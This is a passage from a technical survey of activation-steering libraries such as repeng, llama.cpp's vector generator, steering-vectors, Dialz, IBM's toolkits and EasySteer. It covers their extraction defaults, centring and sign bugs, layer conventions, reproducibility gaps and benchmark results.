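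Another of Vogel's tests casts some doubt on whether the vector's name is accurate. Vogel asked the model whether someone who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions. The unsteered model gave a doubtful answer. It said the intention was honest when the vector was added and not honest when the vector was subtracted. The prompts used to make the vector were about the speaker's own honesty, yet the vector changed the model's judgment of someone else. It may partly work by making words about honesty more likely, but Vogel leaves the explanation open.

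Small changes in a persona's wording can bring other concepts into the vector. For a vector about psychedelic drugs, Vogel used the phrase "sober from psychedelic drugs" because "sober" alone would have mixed in alcohol. A vector for self-awareness was mixed with human emotion, and the steered model described itself as a system for understanding people's feelings. Vogel did not find a wording that better separated self-awareness from emotion.

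### Why the default method works, and when it fails

The default extraction method in repeng is pca_diff. In *Two bugs in repeng*, a developer who writes as bamdad reports that it subtracts the negative activations from the positive ones and fits one component to the differences with scikit-learn's *PCA* class, which centres the differences first. Vogel's script never reverses a pair, so by the calculation in the previous section, centring completely removes any difference that is the same in every pair.

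The honesty vector probably survives because the difference isn't constant. Suppose the persona moves every activation in the same direction $m$ but by a different amount $s_k$ in each pair. Centring then leaves

$$d_k - \bar d = (s_k - \bar s)\,m,$$

and PCA returns the direction of $m$ as long as the amounts vary. If the shifts at three cut-off points are 1, 2 and 3 units, centring leaves −1, 0 and 1. If the shift is 2 units at all three, nothing remains.

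Vogel introduced the cut-off points to get more examples from a short list of facts, but on this account they also supply the variation that the method needs. The list of openings then matters as much as the personas, and pca_diff favours directions in which the persona's effect is uneven, which may not be those in which it is largest on average. Vogel judged by eye that the psychedelic vector was better with slightly fewer openings.

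bamdad found a dataset on which the method fails completely. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompt named a different baseline word each time. This is a natural way to build a vector for a single concept, and the average difference is the activation for oceans minus the average for the other words. Centring subtracts exactly that. What remains is the variation among the baseline words, and the cosine between repeng's direction and the first principal component of the negative activations alone was 1.000 at every layer. When bamdad split the data in half and made a vector from each, their agreement was only about 0.1 to 0.4, compared with about 0.98 for the difference in means. bamdad makes no claim about repeng's usual datasets, in which the positive prompts vary too.

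A second method, pca_center, may avoid this failure. Vogel describes it in the changelog as more accurate but gives no formula. Judging by its name, it may be the midpoint variant that Xu and colleagues describe, which centring leaves unchanged. If so, the oceans vector would be close to the difference in means, provided the baseline words don't vary too much among themselves.

bamdad's other finding affects people who change nothing at all. For activations more than 500 numbers wide, which includes practically every current language model, the default setting makes scikit-learn choose a randomised algorithm, and repeng doesn't fix the random seed. The same prompts on the same model can therefore give a different vector on each run. For strong concepts the result hardly moves. For weak or abstract ones, bamdad measured cosines between runs of 0.52 to 0.90, or angles of roughly 26 to 59 degrees.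 The proposed fix is one line that selects the exact algorithm. Anyone whose copy lacks it can gauge the problem by training the same vector several times and comparing the results.

### Sign, scale and layers

PCA doesn't determine the sign of a component, so repeng has to choose one for each layer. Vogel says that a positive strength moves the model towards the positive examples but doesn't give the rule that ensures this. The projection check described earlier would work. An error at a single layer would be hard to notice, because that layer would counteract the others and the vector as a whole would only seem weak.

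The post doesn't describe any rescaling either. A principal component has length 1, so if repeng uses it unscaled, strength 2 adds a vector of length 2 at each steered layer, regardless of the length of the original difference.

In Vogel's examples, the script steers 13 layers, from the 17th from the end to the fifth from the end. The user passes this list when wrapping the model. Vogel uses the same list in the library's README, so it serves as a default for anyone who copies an example. If all 13 directions were identical and had length 1, a strength of 2 would add a total of 26 to the residual stream. The directions differ between layers, so the actual total is smaller, but probably still well above 2.

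Counting from the end makes the list easy to reuse on another model, but the relative depth it covers changes with the number of layers. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, it covers layers 15 to 27 counting from zero, or about 47 to 84 per cent of the way through. In GPT-2-XL, which has 48 layers, it covers layers 31 to 43, or about 65 to 90 per cent.

The point at which the vector is added in each layer is also easy to get wrong. Vogel's simplified code adds the vector before the layer runs, but Vogel warns that the real code is a bit more complex. Someone who builds a tool from the simplified code could add the vector one layer away from where repeng does. The token positions are clearer. Vogel describes a control vector as being "everywhere, on every token, always", which includes the tokens of the user's prompt.

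### What changes between versions

The release dates below come from a package index, and the changes from Vogel's changelog.

| Version | Released | Changes relevant to a vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1.0 | 21 January 2024 | First release |
| 0.2.0 | 4 March 2024 | Arithmetic on vectors; GGUF export |
| 0.2.1 | 5 March 2024 | Support for GPT-2 |
| 0.2.2 | 10 March 2024 | An unspecified bug fix in the control code |
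| 0.3.0 | 2 July 2024 | Withdrawn the same day it was replaced |
| 0.3.1 | 2 July 2024 | pca_center and an experimental method, umap; GGUF import; fix for right-padded models |
| 0.4.0 | 14 December 2024 | Support for sparse autoencoders; fixes for models in bfloat16 |

Users could first choose an extraction method in version 0.3.1, and the old method, pca_diff, remained the default. Running the honesty script on Mistral with versions 0.2.2 and 0.4.0 should therefore produce the same vector, apart from the random variation that bamdad measured.

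Vectors trained on Llama 3 may differ between repeng versions. Before version 0.3.1, repeng had a bug in training vectors on models whose tokenisers pad short prompts on the right, and the changelog names Llama 3 as an example. repeng reads the last token, so the old version was probably reading padding for every prompt shorter than the longest one in its batch. Vogel's dataset consists of openings of many different lengths, so the bug could have affected most of the pairs. The changelog doesn't give the size of the error, and both versions return a vector with no obvious sign of a problem.

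The 0.4.0 fixes for bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, are harder to judge because the entry doesn't describe what went wrong. The same release added support for sparse autoencoders, networks that represent an activation using a few active features from a large set. Vogel had suggested this in the original post, hoping that PCA on cleaner features would remove artefacts such as the "global pandemic" one. A vector made this way also depends on the particular autoencoder, so that needs to be reported too.

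### From Python to llama.cpp

Users can export a vector trained in repeng to a GGUF file with one command and load the file in llama.cpp. A Hugging Face model card for a set of creative-writing vectors describes two options for loading them. `--control-vector` applies a file at a scale of 1.0, and `--control-vector-scaled` lets the user choose the scale. The card's example loads two files at once, one for descriptive storytelling and one for dialogue. A third option, `--control-vector-layer-range`, limits steering to a range of layers, set by its first and last layer.

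These settings don't reproduce Vogel's script by themselves. The script uses strength 2, twice what the plain option gives. It also steers only 13 layers, although the training step fitted directions for 31. If the file contains all 31 and the user sets no range, llama.cpp can steer more than twice as many layers as the script. The two differences have opposite effects on the strength of the intervention, and a user who adjusts the scale until the text looks right could easily miss both. To match the script's layers, the user has to convert its negative layer numbers into ordinary ones and pass them as a range.

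Someone who receives a control vector file can use it to steer a model, but can't reproduce the vector from the file alone. llama.cpp's *cvector-generator.cpp* writes only three metadata entries: a label marking the file as a control vector, a model hint, and the number of layers. The hint is only the name of the model's architecture, such as "llama", which many models share. The file has no fields for the exact model, the prompts, the chat template, the read position, the extraction method, the software version, or the strength and layers that worked.

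Since version 0.3.1, repeng can also import control vectors from GGUF files. Users can therefore compare vectors exported by two people layer by layer, as long as both people used the same model and numbered the layers the same way.

### llama.cpp's own generator

llama.cpp can also make control vectors without Python, using a program called cvector-generator. It takes two text files with one prompt per line and treats matching lines as pairs. It doesn't apply a chat template, so the user has to type the template's markers into the files.

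llama.cpp reads activations at different token positions from repeng. The program pads the shorter prompt in each pair with spaces, records the output of every layer except the last at each token, and subtracts one prompt's outputs from the other's at each position. It discards the positions before the prompts first differ, where the activations are identical, and keeps the rest. Then it pools the differences from all pairs and applies PCA, or takes their mean if the user chooses that option. Long prompts count for more than short ones because they contribute more positions.

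Vogel's persona prompts work poorly with this procedure. Suppose "untruthful" takes two more tokens than "honest". After that word, each word comes two tokens earlier in the honest prompt, so llama.cpp subtracts activations at mismatched words. It also compares the last two tokens of the untruthful prompt with the spaces that pad the honest one. repeng avoids this by comparing only the final tokens, which are the same in both prompts. The two programs could therefore produce different vectors from the same prompts, mainly because of this misalignment.

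The commit notes for llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* (2024) show that the developers added the generator on 15 June 2024 and changed it substantially ten days later. The notes for the change include "fix inverted vector", so a vector file made in those ten days may point in the wrong direction. The same change added the mean method, removed a file of completions, and raised the default PCA batch size from 20 to 100, as shown in llama.cpp's *cvector* code. If a report names only "llama.cpp" and doesn't give a build number, readers can't tell which version of the generator it used.

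### Full-precision vectors on compressed models

Most people who use llama.cpp run a quantised model, whose weights take up fewer bits than the original's. A common format, Q4_K_M, stores most weights in about four bits instead of 16. Rounding the weights changes the activations a little at each layer, and the changes can build up. repeng's example computes its vector from the 16-bit model, so when llama.cpp runs a quantised version, it adds the vector to a residual stream slightly different from the one used to compute it.

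Vogel says an exported vector works "with any quant" but gives no measurements. The claim is plausible for strong concepts and mild quantization, which keeps the number of dimensions the same and preserves most of the model's computation. Heavier quantization could change the concept's direction or the strength at which the output becomes incoherent. If the useful range is as narrow as in the honesty example, even a modest change in the best strength would be noticeable.

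llama.cpp's generator avoids the mismatch by extracting from the compressed model itself, and the examples for llama.cpp's *cvector-generator* all use a Q4_K_M file. It could also measure the gap. A user would run it twice with the same prompts, once on the 16-bit model and once on the compressed one, and calculate the cosine at each layer. Comparing a repeng vector with a generator vector would not answer the question, because the two programs read different tokens.

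### Mixture-of-experts models

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains several MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. According to Vogel's README, training vectors doesn't currently work on these models, such as Mixtral, but the problem is fixable in theory with some work.

The original repository's README contained the warning in December 2024, the month version 0.4.0 was released, and that version's changelog lists nothing that removes the limit. In August 2026, the warning was still in a fork's copy of Vogel's README. A fork is a separate copy of a repository and can lag behind the original, so this is not conclusive. Still, for anyone planning to use repeng on a mixture-of-experts model in late 2026, it is safer to assume that the limit applies until a test on that model shows otherwise.

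The obstacle seems to be in repeng's code, not in the method. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts' combined output is added to the residual stream just as an ordinary MLP's output is, so there is still one activation per layer and token to record. The developer of saklas, which uses the same contrastive PCA approach, lists OpenAI's gpt-oss, a mixture-of-experts model, among the models tested. llama.cpp's generator also reads the output of whole layers, after the outputs of any experts have been combined.

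## Libraries for Hugging Face models: steering-vectors, Dialz and IBM's toolkits

Researchers who load models through Hugging Face's Transformers library can also use general-purpose steering libraries, including steering-vectors, Dialz, and IBM's activation-steering and AI Steerability 360. These libraries accept many kinds of contrast prompts and offer several extraction methods. Their default settings matter a good deal because they affect the vector whenever the user doesn't change them.

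The table shows what three of the libraries do when the user sets as few options as possible. AI Steerability 360 contains many methods, and its column describes its version of contrastive activation addition. The activation-steering library has no column because its README gives a default only for the extraction method and leaves the rest to a tutorial.

| Choice | steering-vectors | Dialz | AI Steerability 360 |
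|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Pairs of strings | Pairs that the user types, generates or loads by name | Prompts with a positive and a negative completion |
| Chat template | None | Probably applied to generated and loaded pairs | Not specified |
| Read position | Last token | Last token | Last token |
| Layers | All | User's choice | User's choice |
| Direction | Difference in means | PCA | Difference in means |
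| Length of the vector | Original | 1 | Optional scaling to 1 |
| Injection positions | Every token | Not specified | After the prompt in the description, "all" in the example |
| Kept with the vector | Layer numbers and type of component | Not specified | Method settings and model name, in separate objects |

### steering-vectors: hooks in place of wrappers

The original code for representation engineering and contrastive activation addition replaced a model's layers with custom wrappers. According to Steering Vectors' *About* page, this requires a new wrapper for every model and every type of layer, and it changes the model's architecture, which can cause unexpected behaviour if the user doesn't know about it. The steering-vectors library avoids both problems by using PyTorch hooks.

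Hooks stay attached until they are removed, so a script that patches the model twice without removing the first patch doubles the steering strength. Similarly, a baseline measured with a patch still attached is not an unsteered baseline. The library's `apply` method removes the hooks automatically at the end of a block of code, while `patch_activations` leaves that to the user.

To attach a hook, the library must find the model's layers, whose names vary between architectures, such as "transformer.h.0" in GPT-2 and "model.layers.0" in Llama. It infers the naming pattern for most Hugging Face models. If the inferred pattern is wrong, the user can supply a template with a placeholder for the layer number, as Steering Vectors' *Advanced usage* page explains. The user can also pick the attention part, the MLP or a normalisation step inside each layer. A vector from MLP outputs captures only what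 the MLPs add to the residual stream, so it isn't interchangeable with one from whole layers. The library stores this choice and applies the vector to the same component it came from.

Steering Vectors' *train_steering_vector* processes one string at a time by default, so there is no padding and the last token is always a real one. It doesn't apply a chat template. A user who applies one first and passes in the resulting text may get the duplicated opening token that Hugging Face warns about. The extra token wouldn't change which token the library reads, since the library counts from the end, but it could change the activations.

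The default of training on all layers has a larger effect, because `apply` then adds a vector at every one of them. GPT-2 has 12 layers in its smallest version. Suppose the difference between positive and negative prompts grows evenly with depth, so that the vector at layer $l$ is $l/12$ of the one at the last layer, $v_{12}$. At a strength of 1, the additions alone come to

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \dots + 12}{12}\,v_{12} = 6.5\,v_{12}.$$

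The steered activation would move 6.5 times as far as the average distance between the two sets of prompts, not counting any changes in what the layers compute. Anyone using the library to repeat a single-layer experiment has to specify the layer.

Steering Vectors demonstrates these defaults with a short truthfulness example on GPT-2. One pair contrasts "2 + 2 = 4" with "2 + 2 = 7", and another contrasts Paris with Berlin as the capital of France. The script then steers the model as it answers whether crystals have magic healing properties. Because the library reads the last token, the pairs compare activations at "4" and "7", and at "Paris" and "Berlin". With two pairs, much of the vector would come from those particular words. The example leaves room for more pairs, and a long, varied list would average out most of the word differences.

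### Which tokens the library really steers

Users can set a minimum token index to steer only later tokens, such as those in the model's response. The hook in Steering Vectors' *Source code for steering_vectors.steering_vector* counts that index from the start of the text in the current pass through the model. When Transformers generates text, it normally stores its results for earlier tokens and passes only the newest token through the layers. In those passes, a minimum index of 10 selects nothing.

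As the code is written, the setting adds the steering vector to the later part of the prompt but not to the generated tokens. It works as intended if the script turns off the cache or passes the whole text through at once. For a single prompt, the user can instead set the token index to −1, which selects the last token of the prompt and then each new token. The user also has to set the minimum index to None, because `apply` otherwise stops with an error.

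The library can also do something other than add the vector. One built-in option first removes whatever part of the activation already lies along $v$ and then adds $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v + v.$$

If $h$ is (4, 3) and $v$ is (3, 1), plain addition gives (7, 4). The activation already contains 1.5 times $v$, so the option reduces the concept to 1 times $v$, giving (2.5, 2.5). This avoids the overshooting that Im and Li found, but the same vector and strength could appear in two reports of opposite changes if only one experiment used the option.

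The saved vector object contains each layer's vector and the component type, but not the model name, prompts, read position or extraction method. The library's PCA option always returns a vector of length 1, so switching from the default method to PCA without adjusting the strength setting changes both the direction and the size of the intervention.

### Dialz: ready-made contrast prompts

*Dialz* (Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke, 2025) presents a library that also helps users create contrast prompts. Its dataset builder takes two descriptions, such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate", and by default puts "Act as if you are extremely" before each. It combines them with sentences from one of ten built-in lists, which include sentence openings, writing tasks and questions about gender, race or age. The builder takes the model's name, presumably to apply the right chat template,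 while pairs that the user types in are plain strings.

PCA is the default extraction method. The formula in the paper doesn't subtract the mean from the pair differences, so it keeps the direction they share. If the code passes those differences to scikit-learn's PCA class, the class subtracts their mean first and finds the direction in which they vary most. Users can avoid this uncertainty by choosing the difference in means instead.

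Dialz can load datasets from earlier studies, but loading them doesn't reproduce the original vectors. The answer-letter examples from Panickssery and colleagues end in "(A)" or "(B)", so Dialz may read the closing parenthesis instead of the letter. Its default PCA may also return the difference between the letters instead of the behaviour, as in the earlier sycophancy example.

The survival-instinct dataset in Dialz also keeps the reversed meaning described earlier, with acceptance of being turned off as its positive side.

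To check a vector, Dialz computes its dot product with a text's activations at chosen layers. By default, the score is the average over all tokens, but it can also be the value at the last token or the highest-scoring one. A dot product grows with the length of the activation, so the very long activations at the start of a text could dominate the result. Suppose the vector has length 1, the first token's activation has length 500 and a cosine of 0.1 with the vector, and the activations of nine other tokens have length 20 and a cosine of 0.5. The first token scores 50 and the others score 10 each, even though their activations align much more closely with the vector.

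The visualisation colours each token by its score. Siddique and colleagues used it with a hallucination vector on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, where layer 18 separated a true sentence from a false one most clearly. In their five example sentence pairs at that layer, many of the incorrect words have higher scores. The display helps users spot an odd vector, but it doesn't measure how often the vector detects false statements.

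### The stereotype experiment

Siddique and colleagues tested Dialz on 150 prompts that DeepSeek R1 wrote to elicit stereotypes, 50 each for race, gender and religion. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 answered them without intervention, with an added sentence asking for a fair and unbiased answer, and with a steering vector. The team built the vectors from sentence pairs in StereoSet, a bias dataset, using 500 pairs for race, 242 for gender and 78 for religion. They steered layers 10 to 19 at a strength of 1. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 (least stereotypical) to 10 (most). The averages in the table varied little over five runs, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.3.

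| Topic | No intervention | Added request | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 7.1 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Gender | 6.5 | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| Religion | 6.3 | 4.8 | 3.2 |

The reductions for race and religion are large. For gender, steering beat the added request by only 0.2 points, which is about as much as results vary between runs. The gender result is therefore weak support for the claim that steering did better in every category.

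Adding the vector made the answers less stereotypical, when it should have made them more so. In the StereoSet examples in the paper's appendix, the stereotyped sentence is the positive one. For example, a mother cooking in the kitchen is positive, and a mother doing yardwork is negative. The code may load the pairs in the opposite order, or PCA may have returned the vector with its sign reversed.

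It is also possible that pushing the model towards stereotypes made it treat the request as offensive and refuse. In the team's sample output, which fits this explanation, the steered model was asked for a story about a stereotypical black man and instead explained why stereotypes are harmful. A refusal would get a low stereotype rating, but Siddique and colleagues don't report how many answers were refusals or how useful the answers were. Running the same vector at −1 would help show which explanation is right. Without that test, a second team that built the vector from the appendix couldn't tell which sign to use.

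### IBM's activation-steering and the centring fix

IBM released activation-steering in 2024 alongside Lee and colleagues' paper *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*. The library extracts vectors from contrastive examples and can make steering depend on the prompt. Users who follow its instructions install the current code from the repository, so those who install it in different months may get different extraction methods.

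The extraction code in IBM's *Activation Steering* (2024) changed twice in the summer of 2025. The README lists a July bug fix called "PCA_centering", credited to the contributor Reason239. In August, IBM added a method called pca_pairwise, made it the default and recommended it for reproducing results "closer to those reported in the paper". It also corrected the demonstration notebooks.

The README doesn't explain the fault, identify the affected versions or mention a rerun of the paper's experiments, so it's unclear whether the fault affected the published results or only the public code. The August entry suggests that the July fix didn't fully bring the library's results into line with the paper, and it describes them only as "closer", so they may still not match. It's worth checking which commit produced any vector from before August 2025.

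The effect of a centring change can be large. PCA can run on the positive and negative activations themselves, and a script can centre them by subtracting either the midpoint of each pair or the average of the whole dataset. Write $a_k$ for the midpoint of pair $k$, $\bar a$ for the average midpoint and $d_k$ for the difference within the pair. With the overall average, PCA looks for the direction of greatest variation in

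$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (a_k-\bar a)(a_k-\bar a)^{\top} + \frac{1}{4N}\sum_k d_k d_k^{\top}.$$

The sum over midpoints measures how the pairs differ from one another, such as in topic. Subtracting each pair's midpoint removes that sum and leaves only the contrast. Suppose every pair has the difference (2, 0) and the three midpoints are (0, −3), (0, 0) and (0, 3). The contrast contributes a variance of 1 along the first coordinate, and the topics contribute 6 along the second. PCA therefore returns the topic direction (0, 1) with overall centring and the concept direction (1, 0) with pairwise centring. The name pca_pairwise suggests pairwise centring, though the July fault may have been something else.

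### Steering only some prompts

A refusal vector added to every prompt makes a model refuse harmless requests too. Conditional steering adds the vector only if the prompt meets a condition, such as being a request for legal advice. IBM's *CAST* documentation includes the source code of the version in AI Steerability 360. The code averages the activations over the prompt's tokens at a chosen layer to get $\bar h$, then compares that average with its projection onto a condition vector $c$:

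$$p = \tanh\!\left(\frac{c\,c^{\top}}{c\cdot c}\,\bar h\right), \qquad s = \cos(\bar h, p).$$

Tanh limits each number to between −1 and 1. If the similarity $s$ is on the required side of a threshold, the code adds a separate behaviour vector at the user's chosen layers, for the prompt and every generated token. The default threshold is 0.5 and the default strength is 1. Reversing the condition vector $c$ doesn't change $s$, because $c$ appears twice in the projection. PCA's arbitrary choice of sign therefore matters only for the behaviour vector.

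The setting that controls the direction of the comparison is easy to misread. The default, "larger", means that the *threshold* is larger than the similarity. If $\bar h$ is (4, 3) and $c$ is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the default does not steer this prompt, but it does steer prompts with a similarity below 0.5. To steer prompts that match the condition, the user has to choose "smaller". A paper that reports "threshold 0.5, larger" could easily lead a second team to steer the wrong prompts.

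The listed code also checks and steers only the first prompt in a batch. If a benchmark processed eight prompts at once, a vector that changes 80 per cent of answers would appear to change 10 per cent, and the user would see no error.

Layer numbers also aren't interchangeable between the libraries. The conditional code adds its vector before a layer runs, whereas steering-vectors adds it afterwards. If both count from zero, layer 15 in the conditional code corresponds to layer 14 in steering-vectors.

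### AI Steerability 360: many methods behind one interface

IBM's *AI Steerability 360* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2026) is a much broader toolkit. It divides steering methods, or controls, into four kinds. Input controls change the prompt, structural controls change the model's weights or architecture, state controls, which include concept vectors, change activations or attention while the model runs, and output controls change how the model picks words.

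A pipeline joins a model to one or more controls. According to IBM's *API reference*, a pipeline applies its controls in a fixed order and accepts at most one of each kind, so a user can combine a concept vector with fine-tuning but can't put two concept-vector controls in one pipeline.

For activation steering, the toolkit splits each method into four parts. An estimator finds the vector, a selector picks the layer, a transform changes the activation, and a gate determines whether to steer at a given step. This split makes methods easier to compare. For example, activation addition and contrastive activation addition both use an additive transform and an always-open gate, but their estimators differ.

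The toolkit demonstrates older methods with settings that don't always match the original experiments. For sycophancy, Miehling and colleagues steer Llama 2 7B Chat at layer 15 with a strength of −10, whereas Panickssery and colleagues used layer 13 and strengths of −1 and 1 for their main results on that model. Miehling and colleagues describe the method as adding the vector after the user's prompt, but their example sets the token scope to "all". They show one prompt, on which the unsteered model agrees with the user and the steered model declines to give an opinion.

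IBM's notebook for Activation Addition (ActAdd) uses GPT-2-XL, as Turner and colleagues did. It adds a wedding vector at layer 20 with a strength of 4, and two of the four completions mention weddings. Turner's team had a far higher success rate at layer 6, but four completions are too few to tell whether the toolkit's version is weaker. The notebook samples its text without setting a random seed, so rerunning it will probably give different completions.

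The notebook also starts the addition at token position 1, with no indication of whether positions are counted from 0 or 1. Hugging Face's GPT-2 tokeniser doesn't add a start-of-text token, so in "I hate you because" position 1 could be "I" or "hate".

### The benchmark and its example

The toolkit's benchmark class runs several pipelines on the same task and scores them with the same measures. It can also try a range of settings and generate several answers per prompt. This would suit a comparison of concept-vector methods well, but the paper's main comparison concerns PASTA, a different kind of state control that increases the attention a model gives to chosen parts of the prompt.

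Miehling and colleagues applied PASTA, a method meant to improve instruction following, to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and measured whether the answers followed instructions such as "do not use any commas". They compared the unsteered model with six strengths from 5 to 30, generating ten answers per prompt, and used a separate reward model to rate their quality. Strengths of about 10 to 15 worked best. At higher strengths, both answer quality and instruction following got worse. Another group that tested only a strength of 30 could wrongly conclude that PASTA doesn't work.

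They also combined PASTA with an output control called DeAL, which searches ahead through possible continuations. On TruthfulQA, the combination could balance truthfulness and informativeness better than either control alone. They hypothesize that PASTA gives the search better candidates. The paper doesn't include a benchmark of activation addition against contrastive activation addition or conditional steering.

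Slow text generation is one obstacle to testing on large benchmarks such as MMLU, which Miehling and colleagues would ideally use to check a steered model's general abilities. The toolkit generates text through Transformers, which they describe as significantly slower than engines such as vLLM. They plan to support a tool that brings hooks to vLLM.

### What the configuration records

The settings object for contrastive activation addition includes the prompt pairs, extraction method, read position, layer, strength, scaling and token scope. The pipeline object adds the model and tokeniser names and any loading options. A script that keeps both objects preserves much more than a vector file from steering-vectors does.

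The pipeline's configuration doesn't record everything needed for an exact rerun. The user passes the sampling settings to the generation function instead, and has to set any random seed separately. The configuration identifies the model's revision only if the user includes it in the loading options. The layer used for activation addition can also go unrecorded, because if the user doesn't specify one, the toolkit picks a layer about 20 per cent of the way through the model, which is around layer 9 or 10 in the 48-layer GPT-2-XL. A report of the results should state which layer the toolkit chose.

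IBM's *AISteer360* repository had no published releases in March 2026, so a report from around that time needs to give the commit to identify the code. It should also give the Transformers version, since Miehling and colleagues built the toolkit for version 4 and expected version 5 to change its efficiency.

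## EasySteer: steering inside a fast inference engine

An inference engine runs a trained model quickly, usually for many users at once. vLLM is a popular open-source engine, and EasySteer, from researchers at Zhejiang University, adds steering to it. Speed matters for reproduction because searching for a layer and steering strength takes many runs. Trying 28 layers at five strengths on 500 questions requires 70,000 answers.

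### Why research libraries are slow

Part of the gap exists because vLLM is faster than the standard Hugging Face pipeline even without steering. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the two on one GPU, using LLaMA-2-13B and 256-token answers. The pipeline handled 2.8 requests a second and vLLM handled 14.1. One reason is that vLLM wastes less memory. A model stores results for earlier tokens in a KV cache, and vLLM divides this cache into small blocks, which lets more requests fit on the GPU.

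*OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) describes two more techniques. In continuous batching, the engine assembles a new batch for every pass through the model, mixing prompt tokens from some requests with newly generated tokens from others. It flattens them into one table with a row per token. The engine also uses CUDA graphs, which are recordings of GPU operations that it can replay without waiting for the CPU to launch each one.

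Both techniques interfere with hooks. Row 5 of the table could be the fifth token of one person's prompt or the newest token of someone else's answer, and a hook's Python code doesn't run when the engine replays a recording. Research libraries therefore use eager execution, in which the CPU launches every operation separately. Blum and colleagues steered one layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two such libraries. The average wait between tokens was 154 per cent longer with NNsight and 443 per cent longer with TransformerLens than with unsteered vLLM.

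### How EasySteer reaches the activations

EasySteer keeps a list of the class names that different models use for their decoder layers. When vLLM loads a model, EasySteer finds the matching layers and wraps each one. The wrapper takes the layer's output, changes it if the user has asked for steering, and passes it on in its original format. A separate module captures activations through vLLM, so users can extract vectors in the same engine.

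To handle mixed batches, Xu and colleagues added information about each token to the data that vLLM carries through a forward pass. A user can restrict steering by layer, position, specific tokens, or stage (processing the prompt or generating). EasySteer can also apply several vectors at once. If two target the same position, the user chooses whether to add both or give one priority.

### pyreft and EasyEdit2

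Xu and colleagues compared EasySteer with repeng and two other tools. pyreft trains a small intervention on examples while leaving the model's weights alone. Its best-known method, LoReFT, changes an activation $h$ to

$$h' = h + R^{\top}(Wh + b - Rh).$$

The matrix $R$ defines a few directions. The formula replaces the activation's current position along them, $Rh$, with the new position $Wh + b$, where $W$ and $b$ are learned in training. The change depends on $h$, so LoReFT doesn't produce a single concept vector to compare with others by cosine similarity. EasySteer includes a rewritten version of pyreft.

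EasyEdit2 (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the libraries in the previous section. One module generates vectors and another applies them. The project page by ZJUNLP, the group that develops EasyEdit2, gives an example with a single question, a matching answer ("As an AI, I am filled with joy!") and a non-matching answer about having no feelings.

### The speed test

The test used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on one NVIDIA A6000, with competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. The figures below are tokens per second for outputs of up to 2,048 tokens.

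| Setting | One prompt at a time | Batch |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM without steering | 63.6 | 4,308 |
| EasySteer, one layer | 51.9 | 3,936 |
| EasySteer, all 28 layers | 45.1 | 3,619 |
| EasySteer, three vectors at all layers | 32.1 | 3,081 |
| pyreft, all layers | 27.9 | 653 |
| repeng, all layers | 34.7 | 317 |
| EasyEdit2, all layers | 33.9 | Not supported |

With batched prompts, EasySteer was 5.5 times as fast as pyreft and 11.4 times as fast as repeng. With one prompt at a time, it was only 1.3 times as fast as repeng. Most of its advantage therefore comes from handling many requests together, which vLLM is designed to do. The test didn't include an unsteered Transformers run, so it doesn't show how much of the speedup comes from the engine and how much from the steering code. The fivefold gap between unsteered pipelines mentioned above is about as large as EasySteer's lead over pyreft,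 although that gap was measured with a different model and GPU.

The EasyEdit2 row may already be out of date. According to its README, EasyEdit2 can now generate vectors through vLLM with all six listed methods, but it can apply them through vLLM only for contrastive activation addition. The main EasyEdit README announced expanded vLLM support in July 2026.

Xu and colleagues describe the slowdown from steering as modest throughout, but steering with three vectors halved the speed for single prompts. When Blum and colleagues ran four steering methods in EasySteer's eager mode on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, throughput fell by 56 to 82 per cent, compared with the 16 per cent that Xu and colleagues measured for all-layer steering in long batches.

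Different baselines may explain much of this. Blum and colleagues compared EasySteer with vLLM using CUDA graphs, while the example code from Xu and colleagues turns CUDA graphs off. If Xu and colleagues' unsteered baseline also ran without them, it was slow to begin with. Its speed supports this, since it reached 64 tokens a second and a rough calculation puts the limit around 250. The GPU has to read about 3 gigabytes of weights to generate each token, and an A6000 can read about 768 gigabytes a second.

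EasySteer has since added a mode that runs simple single-vector steering inside the CUDA graph. Blum and colleagues found that its overhead was comparable to that of their own system, OrigaMI, which was at most 5.6 per cent on any of their speed measures. For more complex interventions, EasySteer splits the graph and runs the steering step eagerly, which cut throughput by up to 39 per cent, so speed figures for EasySteer are hard to interpret unless they specify the mode.

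The original speed test used only vectors of zeros. This was a sensible way to make the comparison fair, because a real vector can change the length of answers and therefore the amount of work. But adding zeros doesn't change the text, so a tool that added its vector at the wrong layer or skipped half the tokens would have produced the same output. The test therefore measures speed and provides no evidence that the four tools would produce the same steered text.

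### Hallucination: larger gains on multiple choice

To test whether steering works in EasySteer, Xu and colleagues tried five methods on TruthfulQA. They divided the questions in half, made or trained each intervention on one half, tested it on the other, then swapped the halves. For difference in means, PCA and a linear probe (a simple classifier whose weights serve as the vector), they read activations at the final token of truthful and hallucinated answers. The two trained methods were LoReFT and a supervised additive vector (a single vector found by training). The language model DeepSeek V3.1 judged the open-ended answers. The table gives the percentage correct.

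| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B, multiple choice | Qwen2.5-1.5B, open-ended | Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | Llama-3.1-8B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 55.1 | 27.2 | 50.6 | 43.5 |
| Difference in means | 60.1 | 30.1 | 56.8 | 45.9 |
| PCA | 59.2 | 28.5 | 62.7 | 45.3 |
| Linear probe | 56.1 | 25.3 | 56.7 | 44.3 |
| Supervised additive vector | 59.9 | 27.2 | 62.2 | 43.9 |
| LoReFT | 56.4 | 33.4 | 53.1 | 44.4 |

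PCA raised Llama's score on multiple-choice questions by 12 percentage points, which is the paper's headline gain. When Llama wrote its own answers, the gain was less than two points, or 15 more correct answers out of TruthfulQA's 817 questions. A gain that small could easily be due to chance or the judge. LoReFT's six-point gain on Qwen's open-ended answers is more convincing, but the fluency score fell from 3.9 to 3.1.

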